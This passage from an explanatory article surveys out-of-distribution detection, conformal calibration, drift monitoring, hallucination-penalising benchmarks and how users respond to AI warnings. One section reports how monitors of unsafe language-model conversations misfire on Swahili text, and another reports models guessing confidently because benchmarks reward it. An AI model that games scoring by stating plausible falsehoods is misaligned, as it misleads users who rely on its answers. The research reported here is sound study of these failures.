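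Balachandran's solution is to screen new entries without comparing them to the collection. Before launch, the developer sets aside a fixed reserve of ordinary inputs. A new input can enter the collection only if it is more unusual than about 99.4 percent of the reserve, so earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries never exceeded about 11 percent.

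The gate protects the collection, but the collection was of little use. At the same limit on false alarms, the gated detector's detection rate for unfamiliar inputs was typically 11 percentage points lower than that of the original, fixed score alone. On this evidence, a developer would do better to keep the score fixed and update only the threshold. The gate also depends on current ordinary inputs resembling the reserve, and Balachandran tested it on stored data, not in a working hospital or bank.

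People can supply the missing labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a system in which an expert examines every flagged input and a small random sample of the rest. If the sample covers one unflagged input in ten, each unfamiliar input in it counts as ten in the estimate of how many the detector misses. The software then chooses the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the share of unfamiliar inputs missed below a limit, such as 5 percent. At first, the software sends every input to the expert, because the expert has identified too few unfamiliar ones for it to set a safe threshold.

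The "false positives" in the title of that paper are missed detections, so the system's guarantee does not cover false alarms. With the bell curves described above, a detector that missed only 5 percent of unfamiliar inputs would flag 60 percent of ordinary ones. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore uses the expert's labels to improve the score as well as the threshold. Its guarantee holds while conditions are stable, but the miss rate can temporarily exceed the limit after they change.

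### When a harmless group is unfamiliar

An average false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for one group of users. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that flag unsafe conversations with language models. One monitor combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, and its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations. It flagged 98.4 percent of safe conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili, while the safety classifier alone flagged none of them.

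If one user in 200 wrote in Swahili, that group would receive about a third of all false alarms, while the overall false alarm rate would be only 1.5 percent. The flags were false alarms because the monitor was meant to find unsafe conversations, but they would have been correct as reports of extrapolation, since Swahili was unfamiliar to the detector.

After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined what was familiar, the monitor flagged 7.6 percent of the Swahili test conversations. At that rate, Swahili speakers would still get more than seven times as many false alarms as other users. This fix assumes that the developer notices the pattern and that someone who can read Swahili confirms that the flagged conversations are harmless. It also assumes that the monitor would still flag harmful Swahili conversations once the language is familiar, which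 the benchmark couldn't test because it had no such conversations.

### Calibration with ordinary inputs

Instead of guessing at a threshold, a developer can convert each score into a conformal p-value, which ranks a new input against ordinary inputs that the developer held back from training. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes free software for this and points out that with an ordinary score threshold, the false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is in use. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the formula is

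p = (1 + number of held-back scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of held-back inputs. Suppose a hospital holds back 19 ordinary patients, and the three highest scores among them are 2.8, 3.5 and 5.0. The software flags new patients with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| New patient's score | Held-back scores at least as high | p-value | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 | No |
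| 4.1 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No |
| 6.3 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |

If a new patient is ordinary, his score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 existing patients, so he has a 1 in 20 chance of coming top and triggering a false alarm. This holds for any score and doesn't require a bell curve. But with 19 patients, no p-value can be lower than 0.05. A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would require at least 249 patients.

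The p-value is not the probability that the patient is ordinary. In the example of a million inputs, a detector that flagged every p-value of 0.05 or less would have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, yet more than 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a score unrelated to familiarity would satisfy it and catch 5 percent of unfamiliar inputs by chance.

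Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that the limit holds only on average over the possible sets of ordinary inputs a developer might hold back. A hospital has only one such set, and its false-alarm rate may exceed the limit. If many hospitals each used 19 patients, about 14 percent of them would have a false-alarm rate above 10 percent. With 999 patients each, about 95 percent of hospitals would have a rate between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Bates and colleagues also developed stricter p-values that keep the rate within the limit for a chosen share of such hospitals but detect fewer outliers.

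The guarantee fails if ordinary patients change after the hospital has collected its set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, calls the guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". The hospital can replace the set regularly, but someone has to confirm that the new patients are ordinary.

Limiting the false alarm rate of each check may also be the wrong approach, because false alarms accumulate over a task. If a monitor checks a robot 100 times during a task, and each check independently has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 63 percent of successful tasks will have at least one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the conformal method to whole runs, which limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. This guarantee also requires conditions to stay the same.

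### Limiting the share of wrong flags

An operator who examines many inputs together can limit the share of flags that are wrong, which is closer to what reviewers care about. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The software sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest and looks for the largest k for which

k-th lowest p-value ≤ kq / m,

where q is the share of wrong flags that the operator will tolerate. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

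All the p-values depend on the same held-back inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if those inputs happen to have low scores, every new input will tend to get a low p-value. This dependence could have undermined the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but Bates and colleagues proved that it still limits the share of wrong flags, although again only on average, so every flag on a particular day could be wrong. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this weakness with limits on the actual share instead of its average.

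The procedure needs a lot of ordinary data when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 patients together, allows 10 percent of flags to be wrong and has held back data from 999 ordinary patients. The lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which satisfies the rule only when k is at least 10, so the software has to flag at least ten patients or none. It would need data from at least 9,999 held-back patients to flag a single unusual one. The hospital also has to wait for all 1,000 patients before it can flag any, which is too late for a doctor who has to decide about the first one.

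The procedure also doesn't improve the score. If an operator required half the flags to be correct in the bell-curve example, the software would raise about 200 flags per million inputs and miss 99 percent of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Levels instead of a yes-or-no flag

A single threshold discards information, because an input just above it gets the same flag as one far above it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest treating the score as an input to a later decision. Software could show the doctor that a patient is more unusual than 99.9 percent of the ordinary patients held back for comparison, or show two or three levels of warning.

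In the bell-curve example, about 345 of the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs out of a million are unfamiliar, compared with only about 7 percent of the other 52,500 inputs above the original threshold. A strong warning for the first group and a quiet note for the second would show users this difference. An exact percentage is justified only if the developer has held back enough ordinary inputs. With only 19 of them, the software can't distinguish the most unusual 5 percent of inputs from the most unusual 0.1 percent.

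Ranking also lets an organisation fit the number of alerts to its staff. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by how many alerts the operations team can handle, and using the monitor to rank runs for human review. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* applies the same idea to hospital alarms. It measured how well the alarms separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not, but not whether the new cut-off improved care or changed what clinicians did. But a limit based on workload can leave serious cases unread on a day when many unusual patients arrive.

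### Alarms only for harmful changes

Drift monitors, which compare batches, also become more likely to raise a false alarm as checks are repeated. If a hospital tests for a change every week and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used. A control chart plots a summary figure over time and raises an alarm when the figure leaves its normal range. Its designers weigh false alarms against delay in noticing a real change.

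Many real changes in the data do no harm, so some monitors test for a loss of accuracy instead. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test that an operator can run continuously while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a limit. The test requires true outcomes for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. A hospital that predicts complications after surgery, for example, would eventually learn which patients had them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proves a similar limit on false alarms, under stated assumptions, for a monitor that works without true outcomes.

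*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that also works without outcomes. The developer trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. Before launch, the software takes many batches of ordinary inputs and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction in each batch. After launch, it calculates the same rate for each new batch, without needing the training data, and raises an alarm if the rate is higher than, say, 95 percent of those recorded before launch.

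Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones. Accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Accuracy fell as the share of older patients grew, and both D3M and the other monitors in the comparison detected the change.

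Small batches gave less reliable results. On a heart disease dataset with patients from different hospitals, D3M detected the harmful change in 25 percent of trials with 20 patients and 69 percent with 50. The detection rate also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. On microscope images of lymph nodes, however, D3M detected the change in 89 percent of trials with only 10 images.

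D3M relies on the versions disagreeing more when the model becomes less accurate. They all come from the same training data, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Like other batch monitors, D3M can't flag an individual patient.

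## What reporting costs in accuracy

A developer who has false alarms under control might still object that reporting extrapolation would make the product less accurate. The developer might mean that training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs worsens its predictions, that withholding flagged answers leaves users with fewer correct ones, or that only a simple, less accurate model can signal its limits. Only the second claim is true of every useful detector, and a product can avoid that loss by showing the answer and the flag together.

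### Training a model on outliers

Outlier exposure is a way of training a classifier on two sets of examples: ordinary ones with labels, and outliers that belong to none of its classes. The developer minimises

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

The first term, the usual training loss, averages the cross-entropy ℓ over ordinary examples x with labels y. It is low when the model f gives the right labels high probability. The second term applies the same measure to the outliers x′, but their target u gives every class the same probability. The weight α sets how much the outliers count.

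With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when the model gives each class a probability of 10 percent. If the model instead gives "cat" a probability of 95 percent and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the loss is 4.68. Training therefore pushes the model toward lower confidence on outliers, which makes the maximum softmax probability better at detecting them.

Li and colleagues measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with and without outlier exposure (α = 0.5), using three random starts for each method. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six collections of unfamiliar images, but not on handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from photographs.

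Accuracy fell significantly on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and by more than 10 percent under covariate shift. The shifted images included pictures of the same kinds of object from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and heavy compression.

Li and colleagues blame the training for making the model uncertain about such a wide range of inputs. Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, so a model can become less certain without becoming less accurate. If the probability of "cat" for a foggy image of a cat drops from 90 to 40 percent, the answer is still right as long as every other class stays below 40 percent. Since accuracy fell, the training must also have changed which class ranked first for some inputs, which happens more easily when the probabilities are close together.

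The experiment used one small network, one collection of outliers and one value of α. Setting α to zero gives ordinary training, so a smaller value would probably have reduced accuracy less and brought less benefit. The result shows that the loss of accuracy can be large, but a developer would have to measure it for each product.

Another method gives the model an extra class for inputs that fit none of the others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which were closer to keyboards and porcupines. Training on outliers like these therefore protects mainly against inputs that resemble them, and developers rarely know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

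### Detecting a change or tolerating it

Developers usually want an image classifier to ignore harmless changes. They train it on cropped or brightened copies of each photograph with the label unchanged, and choose network designs that respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Li and colleagues point out that these methods conflict with using the model's predicted probabilities to detect such changes.

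Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces slightly brighter images. If the classifier works as intended, it gives a bright image the same probabilities as a normal one, so a detector that uses only the probabilities can't detect the difference. The detector can react only if the predictions depend on brightness, which is the fault the developer was trying to remove.

The conflict is strict only for scores that software computes from the model's output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 class scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any class score. A detector that uses the features or the original image could therefore react to a change of scanner while the predictions stayed the same. This may be why the image-based monitors in the mammogram experiment detected a change of scanners that the output-based one usually missed. However,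 the features may not record brightness, because ordinary training doesn't reward the network for keeping information it doesn't need.

Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to handle a change or flag it. They think many users would prefer a model that handles images from another hospital to one that only flags them as different. A hospital might reasonably want both, but it should not expect both from the same set of probabilities.

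### Detection without worse predictions

A post-hoc detector computes its score from a finished model and leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so it cannot make them worse. This is true of maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour search and even ODIN, so the objection that reporting reduces accuracy doesn't apply to most of the detectors developers would consider.

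A developer who relies on a finished network gives up better detection, since that network may never have learned the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. To get the benefit of outlier exposure, the developer could train a second network that way and use it only as a detector. The original network would still make the predictions, but every input would need an extra forward pass.

Accuracy and detection can also improve together. Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers of nine designs and found that the models with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. Some of the improvement is misleading, because a few of the best models had trained on the larger collection that supplied the "unfamiliar" images. A related test used photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories, with thresholds that let 95 percent of ordinary images pass.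 The softmax check missed 83 percent of these photographs with ResNet-18 and 56 percent with a much larger network pretrained on internet images.

For language models, a laboratory can reward honest confidence without giving the model a reason to choose worse answers. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and loses the squared difference between its stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

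p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, and it is then p². A model that is 80 percent likely to be right averages 0.64 points if it reports 80 percent confidence and 0.60 if it reports certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In principle, then, accuracy and honest confidence don't conflict, although confidence in an answer differs from familiarity with the input.

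### Withholding flagged answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases with 90 percent accuracy, and a detector flags 100 of them. The flagged cases are harder, and the model gets only 60 of them right.

| | No detector | Flagged answers withheld | Flag shown beside the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers delivered | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 900 | 840 | 900 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 100, of which 40 flagged |
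| Accuracy of delivered answers | 90% | 93.3% | 90% |

Withholding answers reduces coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer, from 100 to 90 percent. Accuracy on the answered cases rises by 3.3 percentage points, but the share of all cases answered correctly falls from 90 to 84 percent, so users get 60 fewer correct answers per 1,000 inputs. Whether a company sees an improvement or a decline depends on which of these two measures it uses.

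In this example, withholding the flagged answers removes 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Withholding them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the flagged cases go to a person instead, the benefit depends on whether that person does better on them than the model. An expert who got 95 of the 100 right would bring the total to 935 correct answers, but would have to review all 100 cases.

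Withholding answers on flagged cases raises accuracy only if the model does worse on those cases. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a detector that flagged 100 cases at random would withhold about 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, leaving accuracy on the rest at about 90 percent. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs could do little better if the model handled most of those inputs as well as familiar ones.

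A flag shown beside the answer avoids the loss, since users still receive all 900 correct answers. But 60 of those answers carry a warning, and some users may wrongly discard them.

### How grading makes the loss look larger

Most tests of language models treat a withheld answer as a failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech compare such tests to an exam in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under these rules it scores higher on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. The researchers argue that models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, partly because laboratories develop them to do well on such tests.

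"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a false answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

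Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p > L / (1 + L). With a penalty of three points, answering pays only above 75 percent confidence. Under that rule, the model with 1,000 cases would score 600 points if it answered everything and 660 if it withheld the 100 flagged answers. Under ordinary grading, it would score 900 and 840.

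Some human exams, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers, as a student would. They also want the best-known benchmarks to change, because a separate test for hallucination would have little effect while all the others rewarded guessing.

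Two OpenAI models show the effect of the rules. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly, compared with 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8 percent wrong and declined to answer most of the rest. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 percent correctly and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from withholding answers rather than from knowing less.

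Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations in four models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent and declined to answer otherwise. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
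|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about four wrong answers for every right one. A laboratory that looked only at accuracy would see it fall by 7 percentage points and might reject the method.

When the question stated the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score, with or without a penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the procedure was different because the model never declined to answer and instead chose the better of its two answers, which improved scores by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Even with the rules stated, the models were not cautious enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero before the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

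These experiments show which behaviour earns the higher score, but not that a laboratory would produce a more honest model by changing its tests, since nobody trained a model under the new rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge, in favour of the usual tests, that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

A system can report extrapolation without lowering its accuracy score. If separate software displays the flag, the model's answer and grade stay the same. But ordinary benchmarks don't score such flags, so a company gains nothing in the rankings by adding one.

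### What evaluators have changed

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the test in November 2025 and reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Scores can range from −100 to 100, and the best in an early set of results was 13, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

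In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the best score had risen to 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. New incentives can't explain the whole increase, because the models' factual knowledge has also improved.

The new results show how much a ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 percent of answers right, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22 percent were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong and left most of the rest unanswered. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points. The two would be about level with a penalty of half a point, and with a penalty of three points, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2. Both models might decline more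 often if they were told the penalty was so high.

The test also counts towards the company's main ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10 percent of the total to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations. Although accuracy has twice the weight, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by guessing only if the guess had a better than 58 percent chance of being right. This is because the hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all questions, so each wrong answer raises the rate more. The other 85 percent of the ranking comes from other tests, including a set of expert-level exam questions, worth 10 percent, that is scored only on whether the model's answer matches the correct one.

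Laboratories have begun to publish similar figures. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, which left its net score slightly lower. On accuracy alone, the newer model would have looked clearly better. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

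If a wrong answer loses one point, a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent confident. That threshold may suit a quiz, but a doctor asking about a dose would want a much higher one. No single penalty suits every user, which is a reason to state the penalty in the question.

### Whether the model has to be simple

A system can report that it is extrapolating even if no one can follow how its model reaches its outputs. The convex hull test, for example, doesn't use the model at all. The belief that only simple models can signal their limits may come from a debate about explanations. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe the advice of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, and others to avoid "black-box" models in high-stakes decisions because people cannot easily follow how such models reach their outputs.

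Yousefzadeh and Cao give the example of a 55-year-old manager from Thailand in the census data, whom they call Anong. No training record shares her combination of categories, so any model trained on those records, whether a neural network or a set of decision trees, has to extrapolate to predict her income. The same check for extrapolation works with either model, so the developer can choose the more accurate one.

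They also observe that extrapolation tends to be greater on tasks where deep networks outperform simple models, and smaller where the two perform equally well. They suggest that developers could use the extent of extrapolation to choose between the two kinds of model. If the pattern is real, a rule that allowed only simple models would reduce accuracy most on the tasks where extrapolation reports are most informative.

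There is little evidence for the pattern. Yousefzadeh and Cao give no figures for it, and one of their datasets seems to contradict it. More than half of the test records in the FICO credit data were outside the convex hull of the training data, yet a simple model had the best accuracy in a 2018 competition on that data.

The pattern may hold better when comparing tables with photographs, since nearly every new photograph is outside the hull and deep networks are much better at recognising images. But the large number of variables in a photograph could explain both the extrapolation and the advantage of deep networks, even if the two aren't directly linked.

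A simple model sometimes comes with a more useful report, but this is because its data is a table, so the report can name the variables responsible. Yousefzadeh and Cao cite research in which deep networks were no more accurate than simple models on some tasks, especially after modest preparation of the data. A hospital whose doctors want to follow the reasoning could choose a simple model for such a task without losing accuracy.

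## How users and human reviewers respond to warnings

Showing a flag beside an answer does not itself reduce accuracy, but the flag's value depends on how the user responds. The proposal assumes that a doctor will decide better if she sees "Age 70 is outside the training range of 25 to 60" beneath a risk of 12 percent. For that to happen, she has to notice the warning, understand it, have the time and means to act on it, and change her decision only when a change would help. Researchers have found problems at each of these steps, although most of their experiments tested other kinds of warning.

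### Noticing the flag

People who see too many warnings learn to ignore them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians accepted far fewer of their software's recommendations when it made a lot of them. It also cites a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped using AI results because weighing them took so much effort. Engineers can respond to drift monitors the same way. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 18 machine learning engineers, describes false alarms so frequent that some engineers ignored most alerts.

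Ignoring flags can be a reasonable habit. If only one flag in 13 is correct, nearly half of users will find that their first ten flags are all wrong.

People's attention can also fade when every message is sound. Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 people to make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option, read an AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on all but two, which the researchers chose at random. Participants never learned whether an answer was right. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

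Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53 percent of recommendations succeeded in the group with gaps in advice and 38 percent in the group with constant advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts in both groups were about equally receptive at first. When their first answer was wrong, those with constant advice accepted 57 percent of recommendations early on and 41 percent later, while those with gaps accepted 61 percent early on and 67 percent later.

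Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. But they estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained. Since the gaps were random, participants could not learn anything from them about the quality of the advice. A confident specialist may simply pay more attention to software that interrupts less often, which is a reason to limit the number of flags.

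### Understanding it

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret signs of reliability in chatbots' answers. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, conducted interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used chatbots.

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of medical answers marked with confidence levels. All wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't have to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

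In the survey of 1,000 adults, about 95 percent said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online. One of the least common checks was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Even so, 79 percent considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59 percent for everyday matters and 42 percent for games and role-playing.

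Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. The researchers tested five indicators against a plain answer with no indicator.

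| Indicator | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| None | The answer alone |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence in small text below the answer |
| Confidence bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85 or 30 percent |
| Sources | Icons of the sources used |
| Sources with wording | The icons, plus a phrase suggesting high or low confidence |

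The choice of indicator had little effect on first impressions, accounting for at most about 0.4 percent of the variation in any rating. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The prominent bubble left people with a slightly worse impression than the small label, so a bigger message may not be more persuasive.

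People also rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. They rated correct answers above incorrect ones by almost the same amount, so the indicator influenced them about as much as any signs of correctness they could detect in the answer itself.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, new ratings of trust and overall impression no longer differed between indicators. This is only weak evidence against warnings, because a confidence label adds little once the reader knows the truth. The small size of the first effect is more worrying, because a doctor has to decide before she knows the outcome. Trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence.

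Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whatever the confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators also had less influence on medical questions, but the evidence is thin, because in their analysis of perceived accuracy the effect of high or low confidence did not vary significantly by topic.

All of this concerns confidence and source labels rather than extrapolation reports. The experiment also measured only how people perceived a single screenshot and did not measure their decisions. A line about the training range should be easier to interpret than a percentage because it states a fact about the data. But a doctor could still take it to mean that the estimate is wrong, or assume that the model has already adjusted for the patient's age.

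Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, came closer to testing an extrapolation report. They measured how unfamiliar each input was to models that analyse skin photographs, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease, and converted this to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. The score was scaled so that about 95 percent of familiar inputs scored at least 90. Then 192 members of the public judged 24 hypothetical results, half with the score and half without.

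Participants' trust rose and fell with the score, as did their stated willingness to make a medical decision, though willingness changed less. After seeing the examples, they could predict fairly well which new inputs would score highly, especially when the inputs were images. However, the cases were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether participants decided correctly. The name "confidence score" was also misleading, because the number measured familiarity.

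High scores affected trust more than low ones did, which is dangerous when a detector misses unfamiliar inputs. The skin model's accuracy fell from 92 to 74 percent on a second collection of skin images, but the Mahalanobis distance flagged only about 10 percent of them. The rest would have scored 90 or more on the scale Park and colleagues used, and users would probably have trusted the model more on these images than if they had seen no score.

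### Changing the right decisions

A useful warning would make people reject wrong answers and keep right ones. In studies of behavior, warnings often make people follow an AI less whether its answers are right or wrong.

In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways to help people judge when to rely on an AI's answers. Their 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. One method was a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and the third implied the answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, reports that each method reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions of the test. But the methods generally didn't improve people's judgement about when to rely on the AI, and in some versions people became more confident after judging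 badly. Warren and colleagues note that the highlighting also made people more likely to reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged language similarly made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate.

Warnings that lead users to reject more answers can do harm if most of those answers are right. Suppose a detector flags 100 cases and the model is right on 60 of them. If the warnings lead a doctor to replace 30 of the model's answers at random, she discards, on average, 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones. This improves accuracy only if more than 18 of her own 30 answers are right.

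A doctor warned that a patient is unlike any in the training set may not be able to judge the case well herself, because the patient may also be unlike any she has treated. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which information about the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Warnings about extrapolation should help most when the reviewer has experience that the training data lacks, such as when a surgeon who has operated on hundreds of 70-year-olds reviews predictions from a model trained on younger patients.

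People often mistakenly override AI advice even without a warning. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), overriding the advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants who received separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations, responded appropriately in 66.9 percent of trials, compared with 61.8 percent of trials with a single overall recommendation. They did better because they followed the advice more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad.

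The opposite error is also common. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice made people almost entirely unwilling to leave a question unanswered, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no money, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but were right only about a third as often, so some must have given up correct answers of their own. Financial stakes made people more cautious but did not remove the AI's effect.

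This weakens the case for always showing the flag and the answer together. Once the doctor has seen "12 percent", she may base her judgement on it despite the warning beneath it. The software could prompt her for her own estimate first, as Wolczynski and colleagues did with their participants, and then show the model's estimate and the flag. Doing this for every patient would take extra time, so a hospital might require it only for flagged ones.

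### When many flags arrive at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog, which added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

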